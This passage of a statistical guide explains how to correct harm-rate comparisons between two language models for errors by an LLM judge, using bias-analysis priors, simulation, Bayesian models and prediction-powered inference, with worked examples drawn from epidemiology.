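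That range is impossible for model B in the running example, because the judge flagged only 3% of B's responses. Suppose instead that an earlier study of the same judge on other models gave a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 4%. The median is then 2.0%. Treated as a 95% interval, this range implies a standard deviation of 0.36. An analyst who follows Greenland's advice might treat it as an 80% interval, which spans only 2.56 standard deviations. The standard deviation then rises to 0.55, and the 95% prior range widens to 0.7% to 5.7%.

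The same discount is appropriate for an overconfident expert's opinion. Its size is a matter of judgment, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that the new models are no different from the old ones.

### Which shape?

Lash and colleagues compare five shapes for a prior. The table applies them to a team that expects the judge's false-positive rate on model A to lie between 0.5% and 5%:

| Shape | Chance that f_A is above 4.1% | Chance that f_A is above 5% |
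|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0.5% to 5% | 20% | 0% |
| Triangular, with its peak at 2% | 6% | 0% |
| Trapezoidal, flat from 1% to 3% | 6% | 0% |
| Beta, with 95% of its probability in the range | 7% | 2.5% |
| Logit-normal, with 95% of its probability in the range | 5% | 2.5% |

The uniform shape gives the highest chance of exceeding the 4.1% tipping point, almost three times that of the beta shape, because it makes 4.9% as plausible as 2%. It also drops suddenly to zero at its limits. Lash and colleagues call it "exceptionally unrealistic" for these reasons. Triangular and trapezoidal priors have corners but no sudden drops. All three rule out rates outside the range, though an analyst can seldom know that such rates are impossible. Beta and logit-normal priors avoid this problem, but very wide ones can have two peaks, so plotting any prior before using it is wise.

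The tails of a prior are hard to judge by eye. A normal and a logistic distribution look alike, but a value more than three standard deviations from the mean is three times as probable under the logistic.

The evidence on how much the shape of the prior matters is mixed. Lash and colleagues knew of one published comparison, which found little difference between shapes with the same location and spread. *Effect of alcohol consumption on breast cancer* found a large difference, though its priors may also have differed in spread. Assuming equal error rates for women with and without cancer, the upper limit of the corrected odds ratio was 3.4 with beta priors, 6.0 with triangular priors and 11.8 with logit-logistic priors. For a judge, a beta prior is the natural choice when there are labels, and a logit-normal prior when there is only a range.

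### Why the two models' error rates should move together

The same judge, with the same instructions, labels both models' responses. If its false-positive rate on B turned out to be 3%, few people would still expect 0.3% on A. A simulation that draws the two rates independently therefore produces many implausible pairs. Lash and colleagues warn that the corrected results can then be more misleading than the original confidence interval.

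One way to link the rates is to split each into a shared part and a part specific to the model:

logit f_A = m + s + d_A

logit f_B = m + s + d_B

Here m is the judge's typical false-positive rate on the logit scale. The shared term s expresses uncertainty about how prone the judge is to false flags in general. The model-specific terms d_A and d_B express how far each model departs from that general level. All three terms have a mean of zero and vary independently. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

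logit f_A − logit f_B = d_A − d_B

Neither m nor s appears any longer, so the prior on differential error depends only on the model-specific terms. An analyst can be very unsure how often the judge makes false flags and still be confident that the rate is about the same for both models.

The correlation between the two logits is the variance of s divided by the sum of the variances of s and one model-specific term. Chu, Gustafson and Le (2009), in *Bayesian adjustment for exposure misclassification in case-control studies*, set their priors through this correlation, treating 0 as fully differential error and 0.95 as "nearly nondifferential". If both groups have the same median and spread, a correlation of 1 means equal error rates.

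The table uses the prior from the earlier study, which has a median of 2.0% and a standard deviation of 0.55 for each model. Because the false-positive rates are small, the ratio of their odds is close to the ratio of the rates.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of d_A and d_B | 95% range for the ratio of odds | Chance that f_A exceeds f_B by more than 3.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.2 to 4.6 | 5% |
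| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.5 to 2.0 | 0.4% |
| 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.7 to 1.4 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Each model's prior, taken alone, is the same in every row, so an analyst who reported only those two priors would leave out the assumption that matters most.

The alcohol study and the study of vegetarian diets both used a correlation of 0.8, by convention rather than from measurement. For judges, we can roughly check this value against the false-positive rates that Timm and colleagues reported, which were 4.6% on one model and below 3.0% on three others. The first rate is higher than each of the others by at least 0.44 on the logit scale. That gap is about 1.3 standard deviations of the prior on the difference if the correlation is 0.8, and 2.5 if it is 0.95, so 0.95 looks overconfident. However, there were so few false flags that chance could explain much of the gap.

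The correlation also affects the conclusions an analyst can draw from a small validation sample. The 16% chance in the example with 100 labels per model came from two independent uniform priors, under which a false-positive rate of 50% is as plausible as one of 1%. With the prior from the row with a correlation of 0.8, the same labels would leave the chance well below 1%. With so few labels, the choice of prior affects the result more than the labels do. With 1,000 labels per model, the chance is tiny under either prior.

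Sensitivity needs the same treatment, with its own shared and model-specific terms. It is also related to the false-positive rate. Greenland explains that a looser criterion raises both, whereas a more accurate method raises sensitivity and lowers the false-positive rate, and these two effects need not cancel out. The R package episensr lets the analyst set at least the correlation between groups.

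### Equality should be the centre of the prior, not an assumption

*How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be*, by Jurek, Greenland and Maldonado, advises against assuming that error rates are exactly equal unless analysts can deduce this from the facts of the situation. This applies even when the judge's error rates on two models are probably similar, because approximately equal error rates do not guarantee that the observed gap understates the true one.

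Such a deduction is rarely possible for language models. It would work if A and B were the same model running on two sets of servers, because their responses would come from the same distribution. It does not work for a model and its successor, because further training changes how a model writes.

Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005) point out in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects* that bias describes the average estimate. Even if misclassification rates were exactly equal, a single estimate could therefore overstate an effect by chance, despite a bias toward understating it.

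Chu and colleagues measured the cost of assuming equality wrongly. They simulated case-control studies with 880 people in each group, 80 of whom had a validated exposure. In one set, only 4% of the controls were truly exposed, which is close to the harm rates in the running example. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true odds ratio:

| Difference between the groups in both sensitivity and specificity | Equal rates assumed | Correlation of 0.95 | Correlation of 0 |
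|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 99% | 98% |
| 5 points | 60% | 93% | 99% |
| 10 points | 8% | 79% | 98% |
| 15 points | 0.1% | 65% | 99% |

When the error rates were equal, allowing for a difference widened the intervals only modestly compared with assuming equality, by about 13% with a correlation of 0.95 and 29% with a correlation of 0. Wrongly assuming equality was a much more serious error, though less so when the exposure was common. The simulated analyses could also use a validation sample to partly correct a bad prior, which isn't possible for an analyst without one.

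A prior should therefore be centred on equality, unless there is evidence of a difference, and be wide enough to allow for real differences in either direction. The 0.95 column shows the risk of making it too narrow.

### Priors that lean one way

A prior leans if it is centred on a higher error rate for one model than for the other. To set such a prior in the equations above, the analyst would add a constant to the line for A. Adding 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, doubles the odds of a false flag on a typical harmless response from A.

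Labelled data can justify a prior that favours a difference in one direction. The pair Beta(3, 99) and Beta(2, 100) makes the expected false-positive rate 1 percentage point higher on A because the labelled sample contained more false positives on A. A direction chosen by reasoning alone needs more care. *Traditional Dietary Pattern Increases Risk of Prostate Cancer in Argentina* allowed specificities of 0.70 to 0.90 for men with cancer and 0.75 to 1 for men without it, because illness might distort the patients' memory of what they ate. It used the same range of sensitivities for both groups.

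Greenland's discussion of sudden infant death suggests that this account is incomplete. A traumatic event may prompt true memories as well as false ones, so it could raise both sensitivity and false positives, and it is unclear whether the mothers' reports become more or less accurate overall.

If a judge reacts to alarming vocabulary and model A uses more of it than model B, the judge may wrongly flag more of A's refusals and also catch more of A's harmful responses. Both effects raise A's flag rate. An analyst who uses this argument to shift the prior toward a higher false-positive rate for A should also shift it toward a higher sensitivity for A, or explain why not.

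### Who chooses the prior, and when?

The person running the comparison often has an interest in the result. If the maker of model B wants the gap to be real, it could choose a prior centred on equality with a correlation of 0.95, and report a 0.01% chance that false positives alone explain the gap. The maker of model A could argue that the judge probably makes twice as many false flags on A, choose a correlation of 0.5, and report a chance of about 26%. Both priors could start from the same earlier study's median of 2.0%, and neither is obviously absurd.

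A good safeguard is to use several priors and fix them all before anyone sees the flag rates. Three are usually enough:

| Prior | Centre | Correlation | Chance of a difference above 3.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | Twice the odds of a false flag on the model that proves to have the higher flag rate | 0.5 | 26% |
| Neutral | Equal rates | 0.8 | 0.4% |
| Evidence-based, from 1,000 labels per model | Wherever the labels point | None assumed | 0.01% |

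The sceptical prior represents a reader who doubts that the models really differ. Nobody knows in advance which model will look worse, so the protocol has to state the prior's direction as a rule instead of naming a model. If the developer claims that a new model is no worse than the old one, the rule should be reversed to make it likely that the judge's errors have hidden a gap. The values 2 and 0.5 are illustrative. A team should choose its own and justify them with evidence from the most comparable validation studies it can find.

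The evidence-based prior deserves the most weight when the validation sample is large and random. With only 100 labels per model, its 16% would be far above the neutral prior's 0.4%, mostly because it starts from a uniform prior. The protocol should therefore specify the starting prior as well as the number of labels.

The experts who supply ranges should not see the flag rates either, since knowing the tipping point could sway them. They can read a sample of each model's responses with the names removed, to assess how the models' writing might affect the judge without knowing who made each model.

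After the priors are set, the flag rates will still rule out parts of some of them. For example, about 19% of the Beta(2, 100) prior lies above the 3% limit set by B's flag rate. The protocol should specify in advance how the analysis will handle such values.

The choice of prior is still subjective, and analysts may disagree about whether a given prior is cautious or reckless. Greenland prefers to let readers substitute their own priors and repeat the analysis. This is easy for a model comparison because the only data they need are the numbers of flags and responses for each model, which the developer can publish without releasing any harmful responses.

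## How is a probabilistic bias analysis run, and what does it yield?

A probabilistic bias analysis applies the correction formula thousands of times, each time with error rates drawn at random from the priors. The spread of the corrected gaps reflects both chance and uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

### The algorithm

1. Draw one value for each of the four bias parameters from their joint prior, including the correlation between the models.
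2. Correct both flag rates with these values.
3. If the result is impossible, such as a negative harm rate, discard the draw and count it.
4. Otherwise, subtract B's corrected rate from A's and add a random amount for sampling error.
5. Store the gap.
6. Repeat until there are enough stored gaps.
7. Summarise them by their median and by a simulation interval, which runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile.

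For the running example, the program could look like this:

```
discarded = 0
gaps = empty list
repeat until gaps holds 100,000 values:
    draw Se_A, Se_B, f_A, f_B from the joint prior
    if Se_A <= f_A or Se_B <= f_B:
        discarded = discarded + 1; start a new draw
    pi_A = (0.06 - f_A) / (Se_A - f_A)
    pi_B = (0.03 - f_B) / (Se_B - f_B)
    if pi_A or pi_B lies outside 0 to 1:
        discarded = discarded + 1; start a new draw
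    sd = sqrt( 0.06*0.94/2000 / (Se_A - f_A)^2
             + 0.03*0.97/2000 / (Se_B - f_B)^2 )
    append (pi_A - pi_B + normal(0, sd)) to gaps
report the median and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of gaps,
       the share of gaps at or below 0, and the share of draws discarded
```

Suppose the first draw gives a sensitivity of 0.85 on A and 0.78 on B, with false-positive rates of 2.2% and 1.2%. The corrected rates are

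A: (0.06 − 0.022) / (0.85 − 0.022) = 4.6%

B: (0.03 − 0.012) / (0.78 − 0.012) = 2.3%

Both are possible, so the program keeps the draw, which has a gap of 2.2 points. The standard error of this gap is 0.81 points, slightly more than the observed gap's 0.65, because the correction also magnifies chance variation. If the random amount added for sampling error is one standard error below zero, the program stores a gap of 1.4 points and moves on to the next draw.

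Adding a random amount at the end is a shortcut. Corbin, Haslett and colleagues (2017), in *A comparison of sensitivity-specificity imputation, direct imputation and fully Bayesian analysis*, warn that it can seriously understate the contribution of chance, and prefer to resample the data. To do this here, the program can draw a new number of flags for each model before each correction, using a binomial distribution with 2,000 responses and the observed flag rate. With 120 and 60 flags the two approaches should give similar results, but with five flags they might not. If both models answered the same prompts, the program should resample prompts and keep the two responses to each prompt together.

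The number of repetitions affects only how precisely the interval is calculated. With 1,000 stored gaps, the lower limit of the interval in the running example would typically be off by about 0.1 points, and with 100,000 by about 0.01. Published analyses vary widely in how many repetitions they use. Curman and colleagues used 20,000 for each skin disease, and *Effect of alcohol consumption on breast cancer* used 500,000 in all.

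### What the running example yields

Take the neutral prior, in which each false-positive rate has a median of 2.0% and a standard deviation of 0.55 on the logit scale, with a correlation of 0.8 between the models. For each sensitivity, let the prior have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05, again with a correlation of 0.8. The result, next to two simpler analyses, is approximately this:

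| Analysis | Harm gap, in points | 95% interval | Source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rates, uncorrected | 3.0 | 1.7 to 4.3 | Chance |
| One correction, with Se = 0.80 and f = 2.0% for both models | 3.8 | 2.2 to 5.5 | Chance |
| Probabilistic bias analysis | 3.7 | 1.3 to 5.9 | Chance and judge error |

The simulation interval is almost twice as wide as the uncorrected one. About half of its variance comes from judge error, which collecting more responses would not reduce. Roughly 1 stored gap in 300 is zero or negative. Someone who accepts these priors can be confident that model A is more harmful than model B, but not that the gap is at least 2 points.

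The middle row helps check the program. Lash and colleagues advise comparing the simulation with a single correction at the centre of the priors and explaining any discrepancy. Here the medians nearly agree. They also recommend plotting the values the program used against the intended priors, because discarded draws can make the two differ.

### Discarded draws

About 23% of the draws in this analysis fail, nearly all because the false-positive rate drawn for B is above B's flag rate of 3%. The surviving draws therefore no longer follow the analyst's original prior. The median of f_B falls from 2.0% to about 1.7%. The median of f_A also falls to about 1.7% because the prior links the two rates, so the prior stays roughly centred on equal false-positive rates.

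If the correlation had been zero, f_A would have stayed near 2.0%, so discarding draws would have unintentionally shifted the prior by about 0.3 points towards extra false flags on A.

Lash and colleagues see little harm in discarding a small proportion of draws, but want analysts to report how many they discarded. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, an evaluation of a program that looks for strokes in brain scans, treats the proportion of draws that survive as information about whether the prior fits the data. In the running example, the 23% of draws discarded is too many to ignore. It means that the 2.0% from the earlier study of the judge probably overstates how often the judge wrongly flags model B.

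Impossible values are common when the outcome is rare. *Quantitative bias analysis in an asthma study of rescue-recovery workers and volunteers* (Jurek and Maldonado, 2016) uses numbers close to those in the running example. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, 4.9% of the rescue workers caught in the dust cloud reported a new diagnosis of asthma, compared with 2.8% of the others. A validation study of New York firefighters had found a false-positive rate of about 6% for such reports. That rate would produce more false reports than the total number of reports in either group. Jurek and Maldonado, who used fixed values instead of distributions, therefore limited the false-positive rate to 0% or 2%.

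Another option is to move an impossible value to the nearest possible one. Corbin and colleagues did this with data from a New Zealand study of smoking and lung cancer. They deliberately mislabelled some smokers and non-smokers, using a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and tested how well several methods recovered the original odds ratio. The mislabelled data were compatible only with sensitivities above 0.76. When they centred the prior for sensitivity on 0.70, 88% of the draws were too low, and they reset these to 0.77. Even with the prior centred on the correct value of 0.80, 31% of the draws were too low.

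Resetting would work badly for a judge. In the running example, more than a fifth of the draws would have an f_B of almost exactly 3%, which implies that model B produced practically no harmful responses.

### A check without simulation

A short calculation gives the approximate chance that the true gap is zero or reversed. Suppose the judge is equally sensitive on both models, and the prior for f_A − f_B is normal with mean m and standard deviation s. The gap disappears when f_A − f_B reaches about 0.03. The observed gap has a standard error of 0.0065, so

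chance ≈ Φ((m − 0.03) / √(0.0065² + s²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With s at 1 percentage point, the results are:

| Expected difference in false-positive rates (m) | Chance that the gap is zero or reversed |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.6% |
| 1 point | 4.7% |
| 2 points | 20% |

An expected difference of 2 points is too small to explain the observed gap, but it still leaves a one-in-five chance that model A is no more harmful than model B. Checking the prior's centre is therefore at least as important as checking its width.

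The same formula shows the effect of correlation once chance is included. Let both false-positive rates have the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 point each. If ρ is the correlation between them, the standard deviation of the difference is

s = √(2 × (1 − ρ)) × 1 point

| Correlation (ρ) | s, in points | Chance that the gap is zero or reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 2.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.05% |

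The correlation alone cuts the chance by a factor of more than 50. If a published analysis doesn't state the correlation, the program may have drawn the two rates independently.

The formula treats the priors as normal, ignores differences in sensitivity and discards nothing, so it can be inaccurate in the tails. The neutral prior implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 points for f_A − f_B. With that value, the formula gives 0.4%, close to the simulation's 1 in 300 (about 0.3%). A large disagreement between the two would suggest a mistake in the program or a strong influence from something the formula leaves out.

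### Two published analyses

The alcohol study shows how much the answer can depend on the priors. It compared 932 Iranian women who had breast cancer with 1,000 who did not. Only 40 of the patients and 29 of the others said they drank alcohol, and the uncorrected odds ratio was 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 1.91). The researchers suspected that many women had concealed their drinking. They drew error rates from priors of three different shapes, used them to reclassify each woman at random as a drinker or non-drinker, and refitted their statistical model each time. Because this method works on individual records, an analyst can still adjust for other characteristics, such as age and smoking.

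| Shape of prior | Equal error rates | Different error rates, correlation 0.8 | Different error rates, correlation 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular | 1.96 | 1.93 | 2.30 |
| Beta | 1.82 | 2.99 | 5.56 |
| Logit-logistic | 2.29 | 3.65 | 5.67 |

The median odds ratios range from about 1.8 to 3.7 on the same data with equal error rates or a correlation of 0.8, and reach as high as 5.7 with a lower correlation. The study concludes that correction reveals a substantial association between alcohol and breast cancer.

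That conclusion is doubtful, because the priors conflict with the data. Only 2.9% of the women without cancer reported drinking, so the false-positive rate among them cannot have been above 2.9%. The priors for this group centred the rate on 10%, an estimate pooled from studies of other populations. Roughly 95% of the draws from the beta and triangular priors for this group are therefore impossible. The algorithm discarded such draws, so its results rest on the few left at the edge of each prior. The priors' shapes differ most at their edges, which probably explains part of the spread in the table. A developer could easily make the same mistake by borrowing a judge's false-positive rate from a benchmark where models misbehave more often.

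*Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* had better information. Its 11,180 American adults had said whether they were vegetarian and had also listed everything they ate on one or two days. Of the self-described vegetarians, 68% had eaten meat, poultry or fish. The researchers took error rates from these food lists and ran 100,000 simulations for each of several health outcomes. For low bone density, the odds ratios were:

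| Analysis | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Self-described diet, uncorrected | 1.11 | 0.76 to 1.63 |
| Corrected, equal error rates | 2.16 | 1.06 to 4.94 |
| Corrected, different error rates | 1.33 | 0.45 to 3.54 |
| Diet according to the food lists | 1.27 | 0.80 to 2.01 |

Assuming equal error rates produced an apparent doubling of the odds, with an interval that excluded 1. Letting the rates differ brought the estimate close to the one from the food lists and made the interval much wider. The two estimates agree partly because the same lists supplied the error rates, and one or two days of meals are an imperfect guide to a person's diet. Still, the correction that wrongly assumed equal error rates gave an estimate further from the food-list estimate than the uncorrected one was.

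In this study, a correlation of 0.8 between the error rates narrowed the intervals but left the estimates about the same. In a harm comparison, narrowing alone may move zero outside the interval.

The study also included a version that cannot produce impossible values because it draws predictive values instead of sensitivity and specificity. For a judge, these are the share of flagged responses that are harmful and the share of unflagged responses that are harmless. Combining them with the numbers of flagged and unflagged responses always gives a possible harm rate. The bone-density estimate stayed at 1.33, with a narrower interval of 0.64 to 2.65.

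However, predictive values depend on how common harm is, so an analyst cannot safely borrow them from another model. Without labels, the analyst needs a prior for the quantity being estimated. When Corbin and colleagues used this approach with the correct error rates, raising the mean of their prior for the odds ratio among women from 3.5 to 14 moved the median result from 4.8 to 12.6, compared with a true value of 8.2.

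### The Bayesian alternative

A full Bayesian model uses the same priors for the error rates but adds priors for the true harm rates and a formal probability model for the flags:

flags for A ~ Binomial(2,000, Se_A × π_A + f_A × (1 − π_A))

flags for B ~ Binomial(2,000, Se_B × π_B + f_B × (1 − π_B))

The model has six unknowns and only two observed counts, so the priors have to supply the remaining information. Software then searches for combinations of the six values that fit both the priors and the counts. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* (Eusebi, Speybroeck and colleagues, 2023) sets out this model for vaccinated and unvaccinated people whose test results may be wrong.

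They applied a version with equal error rates to data from Ontario, where 57 of 3,874 vaccinated people with symptoms tested positive, compared with 51,220 of 302,761 unvaccinated people. The uncorrected figures imply that the vaccines were about 93% effective. A prior from early hospital studies, with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a false-positive rate of 1%, raised the estimate to about 97%. A prior from Danish surveillance data, with a sensitivity of 0.957 and almost no false positives, left it at about 93%. Most of the difference comes from the false-positive rate, because at 1%, about 38 of the 57 positive tests among vaccinated people would be false.

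The algorithm above, which samples from the priors and then corrects, is only partly Bayesian. *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* calls this method "semi-Bayesian" because it has priors but no formal model linking them to the data. A fully Bayesian model updates the priors with the data, while this method only discards draws that are incompatible with the data.

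In the running example, the difference is small. If the model starts with flat priors for the harm rates, it replaces the sharp cut-off at an f_B of 3% with a gradual one. A value of 2.5% keeps more than nine-tenths of its weight, 3.0% keeps about half and 3.4% keeps less than a fifth. Values just above 3% keep some weight because B's long-run flag rate may be slightly higher than the observed one. Below the cut-off, the flags give almost no information about the judge's error rates, and both methods leave the priors nearly unchanged.

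MacLehose and Gustafson (2012), in *Is probabilistic bias analysis approximately Bayesian?*, found that probabilistic bias analysis and Bayesian analysis can differ substantially, but mostly when the priors are unrealistic. They also found that analysts can detect these cases fairly easily, for example when a high proportion of draws is discarded.

*Accounting for bias due to outcome data missing not at random* (Kawabata, Major-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern with missing data. Both methods performed equally well when given reasonably accurate and precise information about the bias. When that information was very vague, the simpler method did no better than ignoring the bias, whereas the Bayesian model removed most of it because the study's data contained some information about the bias. Two flag counts contain very little, so a developer should not expect a Bayesian model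 to make up for a vague prior on the judge.

The additional priors can also change the result. In the smoking experiment, with error-rate priors centred on the true values, the simpler method gave a median odds ratio of 8.2. A Bayesian model gave 11.6 with vague priors on everything else and 8.0 with informative ones.

The simpler method is adequate for comparing two flag rates when a moderate number of draws are discarded, and it is much easier to explain. A Bayesian model is worth the effort when many draws produce impossible values, when there are very few flags, or when an analyst wants to combine several judges or models in one calculation.

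### Why a simulation interval is not a confidence interval

95% confidence intervals must contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated studies, whatever that value is. A simulation interval has no such guarantee. Corbin and colleagues explain that it may perform well if the real error rates are near the centre of the priors and poorly if they are not.

Suppose the judge does wrongly flag 4.1% of A's harmless responses and 1% of B's, so the true gap is zero. If the developer doesn't know this and uses the neutral prior, most repetitions of the study would give an observed gap near 3 points and a simulation interval of roughly 1.3 to 5.9, which excludes the true gap of zero.

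In a milder case from the smoking experiment, the priors were centred on a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, both higher than the real values. The simulation interval ran from 2.64 to 8.09 and just missed the true odds ratio of 8.18, although the abstract says that these intervals always included the true value.

A Bayesian interval has a more direct meaning. Given the model and all its priors, the true gap has a 95% probability of lying inside it. Gerlach-Wood and colleagues caution that a simulation interval can't necessarily be read this way, though it nearly can when the two methods agree. Likewise, the 1-in-300 figure is approximately the probability that a person with exactly those priors should give to a zero or reversed gap. A person with the sceptical prior should give a much higher probability.

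### Software

Gerlach-Wood and colleagues reviewed 17 tools for measurement error. Five can run a probabilistic analysis, but only two of those, the R package episensr and the web tool apisensr, allow the outcome's error rates to differ between groups, as a judge's error rates may differ between models. Both have extensive documentation and need only the counts of flagged and unflagged responses for each model.

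An evaluator using episensr enters the model as the exposure and the flag as the outcome, with separate priors for the two sensitivities and the two specificities. The package discards impossible draws and prints how many there were. It offers beta priors but not logit-normal ones, and it reports risk ratios and odds ratios instead of differences, so the evaluator needs some extra code to calculate the harm gap.

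The only Bayesian tool in the review is the R package BayesSenMC, which handles misclassified exposures but not misclassified outcomes. An evaluator can work around this limit by entering the two models as the cases and controls and a harmful response as the exposure, because the odds ratio is the same either way. Eusebi and colleagues have also published their code, which uses the free program JAGS and is already set up to compare two groups.

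Many developers will find it simplest to write the program themselves, since the pseudocode above translates almost line by line into R or Python. An easy test is to fix the sensitivity at 0.80 and the false-positive rate at 1% for both models in every draw. The program should then discard no draws and return a median of 3.8 points, with an interval from about 2.2 to 5.4. If f_A is changed to 4.1%, the median should fall to zero.

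## If expert labels exist, why not correct the harm rates directly?

Bias analysis relies on guesses about a judge's error rates, but a developer doesn't need to guess if experts can provide enough good labels for both models' responses. Cornfield could not measure a gene that nobody had identified, whereas a developer can count the judge's mistakes on a few hundred responses that experts have labeled. Measured error rates don't depend on who chose the prior, and the corrected gap comes with an ordinary confidence interval.

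Harm rates can need correction even when the judge and experts agree closely. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons of equally good systems. In one scenario the agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.81, which many researchers would call almost perfect. Tests on the raw scores still found a difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

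### Correcting with measured error rates

Lee and colleagues estimate Se and f from a validation sample and put them into the correction formula. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

[flag rate × (1 − flag rate) / n + (1 − π)² × f(1 − f) / m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se) / m₁] / (Se − f)²

where n is the number of responses that only the judge labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses in the validation sample. Collecting more responses shrinks only the term with n. In simulations with 200 expert labels, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

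The method assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate on the validation sample as on the responses under test. The harm rate can differ between the two sets, so a developer could label one set of responses and reuse the error rates for every later model. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail if length, style or type of prompt affects the judge, and suggest separate error rates for, say, short and long responses. Using the same error rates for both models in a comparison assumes that there is no differential error.

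Once experts have labelled a random sample, the share they mark as harmful already estimates the harm rate, so the judge may add little. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which their correction is more precise than the experts' labels alone. To meet these conditions at a harm rate of 2.5%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 98% on both, even with unlimited responses to judge. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and none was accurate enough for that task.

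### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference usually gets more out of the same labels. It starts from the experts' harm rate in the labelled sample and uses the judge to check whether that sample was typical. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a general form:

harm rate = experts' rate + λ × (flag rate on unlabelled responses − flag rate on labelled responses)

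If the judge flagged 7% of the labelled responses but only 6% of the others, the labelled sample probably contained slightly too many harmful responses, so the formula lowers the experts' rate by an amount that depends on the weight λ. The original method uses λ = 1. PPI++, a refinement, uses the value that minimizes the variance, so a poor judge has little influence on the estimate.

The formula never divides by Se − f, so a weak judge does not make it unstable. Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, even the original method has lower variance than the correction that uses measured error rates.

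Suppose the developer in the running example generates 300 extra responses from each model, and experts label them all:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and the judge flagged it | 11 | 5 |
| Harmful, but the judge missed it | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless, but the judge flagged it | 10 | 4 |
| Harmless, and the judge passed it | 277 | 289 |

The judge's false-positive rate is 3.5% on A and 1.4% on B. The methods give approximately these results:

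| Method | A | B | Gap, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rates, uncorrected | 6.0% | 3.0% | 3.0 | 1.7 to 4.3 |
| Experts' labels alone | 4.3% | 2.3% | 2.0 | −0.9 to 4.9 |
| Measured error rates, separate for each model | 3.1% | 2.3% | 0.8 | −3.0 to 4.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.0 | −2.0 to 4.0 |
| PPI++ | 3.9% | 2.3% | 1.6 | −0.8 to 3.9 |

Every method that uses the expert labels gives a smaller gap, with an interval that includes zero. PPI++ gives the narrowest interval. The judge's 2,000 labels per model are worth about 170 extra expert labels for A and 150 for B, according to a formula that Arawjo recommends for planning. If the judge and experts kept disagreeing at the same rates, the developer would need roughly 700 expert labels per model for the PPI++ interval to exclude zero.

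Arawjo advises having at least 30 labels for each system and a squared correlation between judge and experts of at least 0.4. The example is close to that threshold, at 0.42 for A and 0.38 for B, but 30 labels would be far too few for such rare harms. In more than half of such samples, the judge and the experts would agree on all 30 of B's responses, and the method would then treat the judge as perfect. Arawjo suggests guarding against this by adding two invented disagreements to the sample, one in each direction.

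The choice of responses to label matters as much as their number. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work in this area assumes that sampling does not depend on earlier results. The basic formula fails if experts label only flagged responses. It also fails if the developer improves the judge's prompt after reading the labelled responses, because the judge will make fewer mistakes on those than on the rest.

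### How shared error rates can reverse a comparison

Fiedler examined what happens when analysts use one set of error rates for two models. The study measures a judge's quality with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This equals Se − f, the divisor in the correction formula. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that flags harmful and harmless responses at the same rate has a J of 0. Fiedler writes ΔJ for the difference in the judge's J between the two models.

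If an analyst corrects A's flag rate with error rates measured on B, the result is wrong by

[π_A × (Se_A − Se_B) + (1 − π_A) × (f_A − f_B)] / J_B

The numerator is the distortion already present in the flag rates, and dividing by J makes it larger. In the version of the running example where f_A is 4.1% and the true gap is zero, correcting both flag rates with B's error rates increases the false gap from 3 points to 3.8.

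Fiedler simulated two models whose true accuracy differed by 5 percentage points. When ΔJ was only 0.05, the intervals from shared correction contained the true difference too rarely even at moderate values of J, and the bias grew as J fell. With J at 0.3 for one model and ΔJ at 0.3, shared correction was more biased than the raw scores. PPI++, which used labels from both models, stayed near 95% coverage as J varied and changed little as ΔJ grew.

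The study then turned to real exam questions. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions, and a judge read their reasoning, without the final answer, to decide whether it led to the correct one. The answer key supplied the truth. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets:

| Method | Biology (true difference +0.048) | Maths (true difference +0.003) |
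|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) |
| Shared error rates, measured on Qwen | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) | −0.037 (−0.176 to +0.081) |
| PPI++ | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) |

In biology, the judge recognised 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. As a result, Gemma, the better model, was almost 13 points behind on raw scores, and 33 points behind after both models were corrected with the same error rates. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias. However, this correction divides by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which was 0.09 on Gemma's answers, and dividing by such a small number made the interval too wide to be useful.

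PPI++ got the direction right with half as many labels, but its interval did not contain the true difference, probably by chance. With a judge this weak, PPI++ relies mainly on the labelled questions, which Fiedler drew at random only once. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave a similar estimate of +0.137, which fits this explanation.

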